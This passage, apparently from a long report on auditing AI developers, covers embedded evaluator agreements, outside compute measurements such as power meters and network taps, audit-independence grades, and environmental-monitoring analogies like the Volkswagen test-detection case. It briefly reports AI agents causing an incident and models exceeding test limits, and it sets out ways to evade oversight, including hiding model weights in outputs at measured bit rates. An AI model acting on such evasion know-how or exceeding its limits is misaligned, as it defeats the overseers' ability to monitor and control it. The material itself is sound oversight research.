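| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI pre-approves staff; Apollo can ask for others | Fee —; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
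| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Fee —; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Model internals, including during training | — | — | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some findings |

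Only the agreement between Anthropic and METR gives outside evaluators close to an employee's access, and it still excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic wants its staff to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, still has no agreed scope. thezvi points out that none of the four groups has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

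Apollo has perhaps the hardest task. One of the four claims it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To confirm that none did, Apollo would have to rely largely on what OpenAI's monitoring systems recorded.

### Who chooses the interviewees

Interviews are valuable partly because employees may know things that aren't in the files. Suppose that three of the 60 people on a team know about an unlogged incident. An evaluator who interviews ten people at random has about a 43% chance of meeting at least one of the three, since 1 − (50 × 49 × 48)/(60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.43. If the company chooses the ten, it can reduce that chance to zero. It might do so without meaning to, by offering the managers who know the official procedures best.

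OpenAI employees with something awkward to report would probably hesitate to contact Apollo, because Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who is not on the approved list. Von Arx also told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

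OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally.

Those official statements are important because Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule has a decent reason behind it, since employees can be wrong about projects they don't work on. But it allows OpenAI to keep a true account out of the report if Apollo can't find another source. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

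### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of evaluators' reports.

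Anthropic now has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third tier, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access.

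Earlier reviews took place on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers, who work for METR, changed none of their conclusions. Companies have also tolerated criticism. In May, METR (2026) published its view that a section of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to how much Anthropic had inferred from a small staff survey.

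These examples are encouraging, but the public never sees a review that a company vetoes, so readers can't tell from published reviews how often companies use their veto. A company can also influence a report without vetoing it. METR and Redwood Research, the other nonprofit in the Hugging Face investigation, said they worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They said this affected what they chose to write, edit and redact.

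Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an evaluator. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. It still needs access, which a company can decline to renew.

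Faculty's position is weaker because Anthropic pays for its work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Even an evaluator free of all these pressures can't expect readers to accept a verdict without the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that anyone can clearly verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant's signature is useful because accountants broadly agree on what sound accounts require. Until AI evaluators have similar agreement, outsiders need to see the evidence as well as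 the verdict, so redactions do more harm.

### Trade secrets and security

Giving evaluators this access does create a security problem for the companies. A few evaluators work with several rival developers, and a researcher who spends four months inside OpenAI will learn things that Anthropic or Google would like to know. Reuters's sources said the negotiators had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another.

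Outside organisations can also be less secure than the companies they assess. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The same month, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone outside the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside testing partners. Companies therefore have good reason to keep unreleased models on their own machines.

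A company can protect its secrets and still allow a serious inspection. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar three-week trial in July and August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI, where both had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. The researchers still found several new vulnerabilities.

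The publication terms for that trial are harder to justify. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose independently that it had done so. Saying that a passage was removed rarely reveals what it said, and it keeps readers from mistaking the remaining text for the whole. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

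Some conflicts over access are hard to resolve even when both sides act in good faith, because the same fact can be a valuable secret and essential to judging a risk. For example, a new model design that did more of its reasoning outside readable text would make misbehaviour harder to detect. Competitors would also want to know about it, and Anthropic's agreement with METR puts model architecture off limits.

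### Six people and the company's own databases

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice.

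Some rough arithmetic with invented figures supports him. If six people each read 50 transcripts a day for 80 working days, they will read 24,000, or 0.24% of the total if the company produced ten million. Even if 100 of the ten million showed serious misconduct, readers who chose at random would miss all 100 about 79% of the time. Evaluators therefore have to search with software and AI models instead of reading everything. The Hugging Face investigators did this, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the output of their analysis agents was often wrong or missing key details. Hiring more people would help, but according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR has struggled to find enough researchers.

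A larger team would still be searching the company's own systems. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took at least a week after the first sign of trouble to realise that its own agents were responsible. An evaluator with the same access as OpenAI's staff could have missed this for just as long.

Defenders of embedded evaluation reply that evaluators can state what they could not check. Every agreement should include this right. If Apollo asks for a month of monitoring records and OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so, and readers can discount its conclusions. But evaluators can only report the gaps they know about. If they query the job scheduler for every run that used more than 1,000 chips, they will get every such run it recorded. To find out whether those chips were also doing other work, they would need a reading from outside the scheduler, such as the electricity supplier's meter.

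## The case for measurements the company does not control

An outside measurement, such as the electricity supplier's meter reading, can test claims that a company's own records can't. Suppose a developer says it ran only three training jobs on a cluster in March. A fourth job could be missing from the scheduler's records, like the unlogged email in Zhao's proof. But if that job used 1,000 chips, a meter outside the developer's control would have recorded the extra power they drew.

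People who favour outside measurement conclude from cases like this that, to support a claim that something did not happen, an auditor needs a second record that would have shown it. The company's records are still useful, because a rise in power use means little until someone explains which job caused it. The auditor reconciles the two records, looking for hidden jobs that appear only in the meter readings and invented jobs that appear only in the company's log.

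### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

Nuclear safeguards are the best-developed example of this approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with civilian nuclear plants aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to weapons. Each plant's operator declares what it holds, receives and ships. Inspectors then count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories that the operator doesn't run. They leave seals on containers and cameras running, so they don't have to remeasure everything on the next visit.

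The declarations and measurements go into a simple balance. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 750 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If inspectors find 246 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for. This may only be measurement error, since a 1% error in the 800 kg received would be 8 kg. But the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. A large plant's books can therefore balance exactly even if a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing, which is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

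Computing is harder to inspect than plutonium. An inspector who doubts a plutonium measurement can repeat it next month, because the plutonium is still there. A chip that spent last week on a forbidden training run looks the same as one that sat idle, and if the meter was off that week, nobody can take the reading later. Theft is also harder to detect, because a trained model is a file and copying it leaves the original in place.

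It is also harder to tell what computing power is being used for. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that computing power is much more dual-use than nuclear material. The same chips can serve a chatbot and, hours later, train a forbidden model.

Advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain, which helps inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking the chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

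### Six kinds of outside record

| Method | What it records | Time resolution | Who could corrupt it | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Power drawn by a chip, server or site | From millions of readings a second on one chip to one reading an hour for a site | Anyone who can rewire the supply or adjust the meter | Which model or data the chips worked on; power from hidden cables or generators |
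| Network tap | Fingerprints of traffic entering and leaving a cluster | Each small group of data packets | Anyone who can replace the tap or open another route out | Work whose results stay inside the cluster |
| Logging on the chip | Which software ran, or snapshots of the chip's memory | As often as the design saves a record | The chip's maker, or anyone who extracts its signing key | Chips without the feature |
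| Cloud usage records | Customer, number and type of machines, start and stop times | Usually between a second and an hour | The cloud company, alone or with its customer | What the chips computed; machines from other sources |
| Outside services' logs | Requests that reach the service, with times and network addresses | Usually a second or less | The service's staff, or an intruder | Anything the model does elsewhere |
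| Physical inspection | Number and type of chips, cabling, condition of seals | Weeks or months between visits, or continuous with cameras | Inspectors who take bribes, or staff who move equipment before a visit | What the chips compute; sites that nobody has declared |

Power readings can help distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips doing inference aren't synchronised in this way. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training's synchronised peaks came within about 3% of the maximum rated power, compared with about 21% for inference.

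*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for this rhythm in readings from a meter outside the chips and follows it as its frequency drifts. The researchers had no real readings, so they tested it on simulated ones, and its false alarm rate at a working data centre is still unknown. They also estimated what it would cost an operator to defeat the detector, which is a sensible way to judge the method because an operator could fill the pauses with dummy work but would have to pay for the electricity.

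*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current supplied to a real NVIDIA H200, a powerful AI chip, ten million times a second. Some of the recordings contain training hidden within work that the operator declared as inference. Separating the signals of thousands of chips at once would be a much harder test.

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya and colleagues designed one for the edge of a data centre, where it would take a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The company keeps the traffic, while the auditor gets the fingerprints and can later ask for the data behind any of them.

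The tap is meant to stop the company from getting the results of hidden work out of the cluster unnoticed, not to prevent the work itself. Even this is difficult, because repeating a model's calculation can give slightly different results for innocent technical reasons, and a company could exploit the auditor's tolerance for these differences to hide messages in ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that answers could carry about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of a word), even when an auditor checks them. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Making outputs exactly reproducible would remove most of the hidden capacity in the answers, and the researchers cite software from DeepSeek as evidence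 that this is possible at scale.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that logging on the chip could provide the most detail of any technical method. A chip could attest to the software it runs, or a secure processor attached to it could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But the company physically holds the chip, and anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can sign false statements. Some designs therefore destroy the chip if they detect tampering.

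Cloud usage records are probably the easiest second record to obtain. A developer that rents chips leaves a record with the cloud company, which needs it for billing. Chip-hours are the industry's standard billing unit, as Baker and colleagues note, so an auditor could compare invoices with the job-scheduler log without installing anything. The comparison is weaker if the cloud company has invested in the developer, and it is no use for models that Google trains in its own data centres. Invoices also show only what the customer rented, and 5,000 chips may cost the same whether busy or idle.

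The logs of outside services are different because they record what an agent did on other people's systems. If an agent downloads a package, signs in to a website or sends an email, the server at the other end normally logs the request. Dai and colleagues used a record of this kind when they checked their ledger against the model provider's stored copies. These logs don't depend on the agent staying inside a monitored environment, so they may hold the only trace of an agent that has escaped. But an auditor has to work out which services to ask, and ask them before they delete the logs. Even then, a network address that many people share may not identify the agent.

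Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspection could begin immediately, because counting chips and installing cameras requires no new technology. The other methods also depend on inspection, since someone has to check that no cable bypasses the meter or the tap. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the metered power with the building's cooling equipment and heat output, which could expose an unmetered generator.

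### Balancing a month of computing

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and declares that they performed 7 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. From outside readings, an auditor estimates that the chips averaged 40% of their maximum speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total should be about

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

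The declaration leaves about 3.4 × 10^24 operations unexplained, roughly a third of the total. That is equivalent to 3,250 chips running undeclared work for the whole month.

Before accusing anyone, the auditor should check the 40%. If the chips really averaged 27%, they performed only 7 × 10^24 operations and the declaration is accurate. Baker and colleagues warn that this figure can range from below 1% to about 90%, and that an auditor has no simple way to work it out from power readings. Power use also depends on the type of arithmetic, the amount of data the chip moves and how well the cooling works. They compare three ways to do the accounting:

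- The auditor can assume that the company ran its declared jobs efficiently, and check whether those jobs account for the chip-hours that the meters recorded. An honest company with inefficient software could fail this check.
- The auditor can estimate the number of operations from power readings, and limit how much repeated calculation the company may claim. This requires a good model of how much power each kind of work uses.
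- The auditor can check whether the power readings have the pattern expected from each declared job. A company might defeat this by squeezing a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its pattern.

Suppose the company declares 1.04 × 10^25 operations and this matches the auditor's estimate. If that estimate could be 5% too low, about 5 × 10^23 operations could be missing from the declaration. That is equivalent to 500 chips working all month, and more than the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. On a cluster ten times as large, the same percentage error would mean that ten times as many operations could be missing.

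More meters would remove only some of this error. If each chip had its own meter with an independent error of 5%, most of the errors would cancel and the total would be off by only about 0.05%. An error that affects every chip in the same direction doesn't cancel. If the auditor assumed 40% but the company had quietly reached 50%, the company could perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations and declare only 1.04 × 10^25, hiding 2.6 × 10^24, even if every meter were exactly right.

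The company could also hide work by overstating the computing it did for the jobs it declares. It might claim to have run a job more times than it did, or submit code containing useless calculations that it never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicate jobs and inspecting the code for useless calculations, which they consider harder to catch.

A balance like this is best at ruling out large secret training runs. It is a poor way to find a misbehaving agent, because an agent could do a lot of damage with ten chips, and ten chips running at full speed for a day perform less than 0.01% of the cluster's monthly computation. To find such an agent, an auditor would do better with network records or the logs of the services that the agent attacked.

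### Designs for governments that distrust each other

Most research on these methods concerns treaties between rival governments rather than company audits. Scher and Thiergart ask, among other things, how the United States and China could locate each other's AI chips and confirm that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run.

They compare locating chips through inspections with having the chips report their own position. Inspections could start now but require entry to data centres. Self-reporting chips would not require entry but would need much better protection against tampering.

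Ruling out a large training run is harder. Compute accounting might require a data centre that both governments trust, where they could re-run samples of the declared work. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult. They expect a government could often fool a classifier that relies on power readings, though temporary access to the code would help verification.

They are more hopeful about limiting network connections. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. If each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 200 bytes when sent to a user, the group needs a link of about 51 megabytes a second. If the group tried to join a large training run, exchanging 200 gigabytes of updates over that link would take more than an hour each time, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds. The limit needs only minor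 changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with fewer exchanges, which makes the limit less effective.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a more complete design. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, presents it as a working draft and asks experts to point out mistakes. It would work as follows:

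1. Network taps take fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. For inference, the group could be as small as a few hundred chips. The company and the auditor both store the fingerprints.
2. The company keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating which job each stretch of traffic belongs to.
3. Later, the auditor picks fingerprints at random. The company feeds the matching data into a small set of isolated computers inside its own building.
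4. These computers compare the data with the fingerprints and the manifest, repeat the calculation, and check whether the job broke any rules.
5. The company, the auditor and a third party each trust a different one of these computers. A short result leaves the building only if all of them agree.

If the data is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the company fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, investigators have to find out whether the company made a false declaration or there was a technical fault. Cankaya worries that a cheating company could blame every mismatch on a fault, and that the agreement would soon collapse if auditors treated every fault as cheating. Both sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

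Random checks keep the work manageable. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the company has a million records or a trillion. But if only one record is false, the checks would almost certainly miss it.

The draft also suggests an optional test for hidden data. The auditor fills a machine's free memory with random numbers, then asks for some of them without warning. If that space secretly held another model, the machine would have to fetch the numbers from elsewhere. That takes one or two millionths of a second, about ten times as long as reading local memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an auditor could detect the difference over a network.

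### Grading an audit's independence

Good measurements don't make an audit independent if the company controls the auditor, or if the auditor analyses the measurements with the AI model being audited. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes grading audits from 0 to 3 on three scales.

| Grade | Who audits | On what system | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
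| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different model version, with some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | A different model family, supplier and tools | Signed logs whose fingerprints an outsider has witnessed |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested software |

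The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's auditor who used the company's own model to read the system's account of itself would get 0, however much legal authority the regulator had.

Under this protocol, the auditors list the agents and tools involved, establish who pays and controls whom, compare the AI systems on both sides, grade the records and run their own tests. A named person then signs the opinion, and the report includes all three grades.

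The scale for systems matters more as evaluators rely more on AI models to search records, because similar models tend to miss the same things. The paper cites a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were only about as informative as two independent judges. If the judges' errors have correlation ρ, then *n* judges are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two, and adding more can't raise that above 2.3. Hiring a person or writing a simple fixed check may therefore help more than running another ten models.

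The paper also calculates how well different audits might perform. In one case, a regulator appoints the auditor, who uses unrelated AI systems but sees only the provider's logs. The audit catches 86% of one kind of fault, 100% of a second, and none of two others, which the logs can't reveal. These percentages come from assumed probabilities, not real audits. The zeros are more informative because they follow from relying on the provider's logs, and they stay the same however skilled or independent the auditor is.

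The evidence scale is less useful to an auditor worried about missing events. It ranks records by how well they resist tampering, so a company's own log can score a 3 if attested software wrote it, while an unsigned reading from the electricity supplier would score lower. The protocol handles missing events separately, by requiring a statement of scope for every important record, including whether the observation finished and what it left out.

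An example in the paper shows why measurements the company does not control are necessary. A provider of verification tools observed 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because its software might have stopped reading those pages early and taken a valid fingerprint of only part of each page.

### Secrets, costs and hidden sites

Companies will object that outside measurements could expose their secrets. Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem when inspectors had to examine nuclear warheads without learning how they worked. One system, CIVET, analysed a warhead's radiation with software that both sides helped write, and gave inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. Cankaya's isolated computers apply the same idea to AI, so the company's data never leaves its building. For power meters, Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, whose inspectors read instruments on site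 while the facility's owner watches.

Both sides also have to trust the measuring device. The company may suspect that the auditor's tap is a spying device, and the auditor may suspect that the company has tampered with it. Cankaya reports that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips. Sabotage during manufacture can be almost impossible to see, even with an electron microscope.

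The network tap is designed so that nobody has to trust a shared chip. It uses a passive splitter, which in its simplest form is two fused glass fibres that send the same light two ways. The splitter gives the company a copy of everything the tap sends to the auditor, so the company can recalculate the fingerprints and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The company also controls a device that retransmits the fingerprints, so that their timing can't carry hidden messages from the tap. A second splitter lets the auditor check that this device didn't change the fingerprints. The splitters contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them under a microscope.

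Nobody has built the complete device. A software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues argue that existing network equipment is fast enough, and estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

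The cost of a full system is less certain. Cankaya's target is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a $1 billion cluster, those limits would be $100 million and $10 million. The design also needs cameras, inspections and perhaps guards for as long as the system is running.

Undeclared sites are the most serious gap, and Cankaya and colleagues leave them out of their design. Governments could track chips from the factory, but they would need to start early, since chips already in use are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues would add whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, and suppliers' staff may also know about a hidden data centre. These methods need relatively little preparation, whereas companies will probably be able to evade the technical ones until researchers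 make substantial progress.

Auditing a company is easier than verifying a treaty between rival states. OpenAI can't sabotage chip factories or command an intelligence service, and a government can compel the company's suppliers to cooperate. A regulator could therefore start with electricity readings, cloud invoices, chip counts and requests to outside services, none of which require inventing a new device.

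## Whether self-kept monitoring misses the worst events in other industries

Factories, car makers, oil companies and local governments have kept records of their own pollution for decades, and researchers have compared many of those records with other evidence. Some missed serious events even though nobody had changed an entry, and the cause was often simple arithmetic.

### Why short and rare events disappear

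Suppose a data centre draws a steady 4 megawatts (MW), and one night a hidden job pushes it to 10 MW for two hours. The mean for that day is

(22 × 4 + 2 × 10)/24 = 4.5 MW.

An auditor who receives only daily means sees a day 12.5% above normal, which extra cooling in hot weather might explain. In the monthly mean, the burst adds less than 0.02 MW. Averaging over *T* hours shrinks an excess of height *h* lasting *t* hours to *h* × *t*/*T*, so longer reporting periods make bursts harder to see. The company could easily fix this by also reporting each day's highest reading, which here would be 10 MW.

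Averaging dilutes a rare event, and a small random sample usually won't include it at all. If one transcript in 10,000 shows a harmful act, a random sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9999^300). The auditor would need to read about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance.

An auditor who has found no harmful acts can use this calculation in reverse to work out how common they could still be. If a fraction *p* of the transcripts are harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* clean transcripts, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the harmful fraction is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a developer with ten million transcripts.

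| Clean transcripts in a random sample | Highest harmful fraction the sample leaves plausible | Harmful transcripts that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful transcript. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The rule of three also assumes that the sample is random, which it isn't when the inspection schedule is known. If an inspector comes every sixth day, a factory can comply on those days and break its pollution limit on the other five. After a year, the inspector has made about 60 visits and found no violations. The rule of three would put the violation rate below 3/60, or 5%, when it is 83%. Ten more years of visits would push the bound below 0.5%, while the actual rate stayed at 83%.

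### Cleaner air on monitored days

The United States has monitored air pollution on a schedule like this. Under the Clean Air Act, state and local agencies measure particulate matter, tiny airborne particles from sources such as engines and factories. From 2001 to 2013, about 42% of the monitors took a reading only one day in six. Daily readings were more expensive because staff had to collect filters and send them to a laboratory. A 1993 estimate put the cost of a site at about $21,000 a year on the one-in-six schedule and $41,000 with daily readings. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the monitoring dates on its website before each year began.

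Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to estimate pollution on the other five days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight is blocked by particles in the air, in squares ten kilometres wide. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties over thirteen years. On average, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

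Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. Zou found no gap where nobody had a reason to behave differently, either around sites that took readings every day or around more than 800 monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Where agencies retired a monitor, the gap was about 2.1% while it operated and disappeared afterward. Pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and barely changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back for a day rather than moving their work to the next one.

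The gap averaged 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Zou found almost no gap when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap lasted all year, a county with a true average of 15.5 would record about 14.6 and appear to comply.

Local governments may have helped to coordinate this. When they expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou studied 6,232 of these warnings and found that they were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. Counties with many wood-product factories also had larger gaps. Those factories usually run at about 60% of capacity, so they can reduce output for a day more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

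The problem was when the readings were taken. They may have been accurate for the days they covered, and only the daily satellite data showed that those days were unusual. The satellite measures a whole column of air rather than just the air people breathe, and its data can't identify who reduced pollution. But these limitations were the same on monitored and unmonitored days, so they don't explain the difference.

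Zou doubts that random dates would be an effective remedy, because staff need notice to collect filters and the local government that employs them would know the dates too. More frequent readings helped more. At sites that took a reading every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of the more isolated sites.

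### Monitors that stop when bad air is coming

A monitor meant to run every day can miss the worst days if someone switches it off. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge, causing days of traffic jams. A state air monitor on a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed the gap on an equipment malfunction.

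Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a wider pattern. The EPA normally lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings and ignores the missing days, in effect assuming they were like the others. Suppose the pollution level is 12 on 70 days of a quarter and 30 on the other 20. The true average is 16, above the limit of 15. A monitor that misses the 20 bad days stays within its allowance and reports an average of 12.

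The agencies that run the monitors also forecast pollution and issue public alerts, so the researchers could compare the gaps in each monitor's data with the dates when its agency expected bad air. Jersey City had 21 separate alert episodes from 2007 to 2014. The firehouse monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings. That share fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert, and by nearly 29 points on the alert day and the day before. To test whether chance could explain the result, the researchers replaced the real alert dates with random ones 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced a difference as large.

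The researchers then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. At their threshold, chance alone would flag about 68. Nearly all the extra cases were monitors that produced fewer readings around alerts, not more. The flagged monitors were also clustered, with 23 of 86 flagged in the Phoenix area but very few in Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia, which also had many monitors. Monitors in counties that had violated federal limits were more likely to be flagged.

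EPA officials said agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance so that they would be ready for the pollution. The researchers couldn't rule this out for any particular monitor, but they found that flagged monitors produced fewer readings in years when pollution was close to the limit, while the others showed no such pattern. Using satellite data and atmospheric models, they estimated that particulate levels at the flagged monitors were above 15 on 23% of the missing days. The gaps therefore made the air look cleaner than it was, whether or not the agencies intended this.

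The agencies' monitoring record was incomplete, and their own alerts exposed the gaps. The audited agencies also controlled the alerts, so the alerts were not a second record in the strict sense. They still revealed what was missing because the agencies had published them in advance, for public health reasons, and probably did not expect anyone to compare the two.

Handing the monitors to an outside firm doesn't always solve the problem. China made private companies responsible for running air monitoring stations and did not assign them to their home cities. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that these companies' probability of winning other contracts from the cities they monitored then rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, but satellite measurements did not change. The effect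 depended on officials who were still eligible for promotion, and Fisman and colleagues found none among those aged 58 or over. The companies may have manipulated readings, or the cities may have found ways to keep the air around the stations cleaner. The satellite measurements were a useful check in either case because neither the companies nor the cities operated the satellite.

### Volkswagen's laboratory results

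American regulators used to approve diesel cars mainly by running them on rollers in a laboratory, through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's cars passed. Researchers at West Virginia University then fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted roughly 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it (Thompson et al., 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

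Volkswagen told regulators for more than a year that technical problems explained why its diesel cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests. In September 2015 it admitted that the cars' software detected laboratory tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests.

The manipulation was in the car rather than the record, so the laboratory readings were accurate and a hash chain would have verified every one of them, even though they didn't describe how the car behaved on the road. Zou mentions the scandal because, as with the six-day calendar, the polluter knew when someone was measuring. The road tests worked because the software didn't recognise them as tests. But testing three cars could not show how many others had the same software, or why the road and laboratory readings differed. Regulators needed further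 tests, and the power to withhold approval for new models, to get the explanation.

### A few large methane leaks

Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. Official estimates of how much methane the oil and gas industry leaks are mostly "bottom-up", meaning that someone counts the wells, tanks and compressors and multiplies each count by a typical leak rate. This method works badly when a few sites leak far more than the rest.

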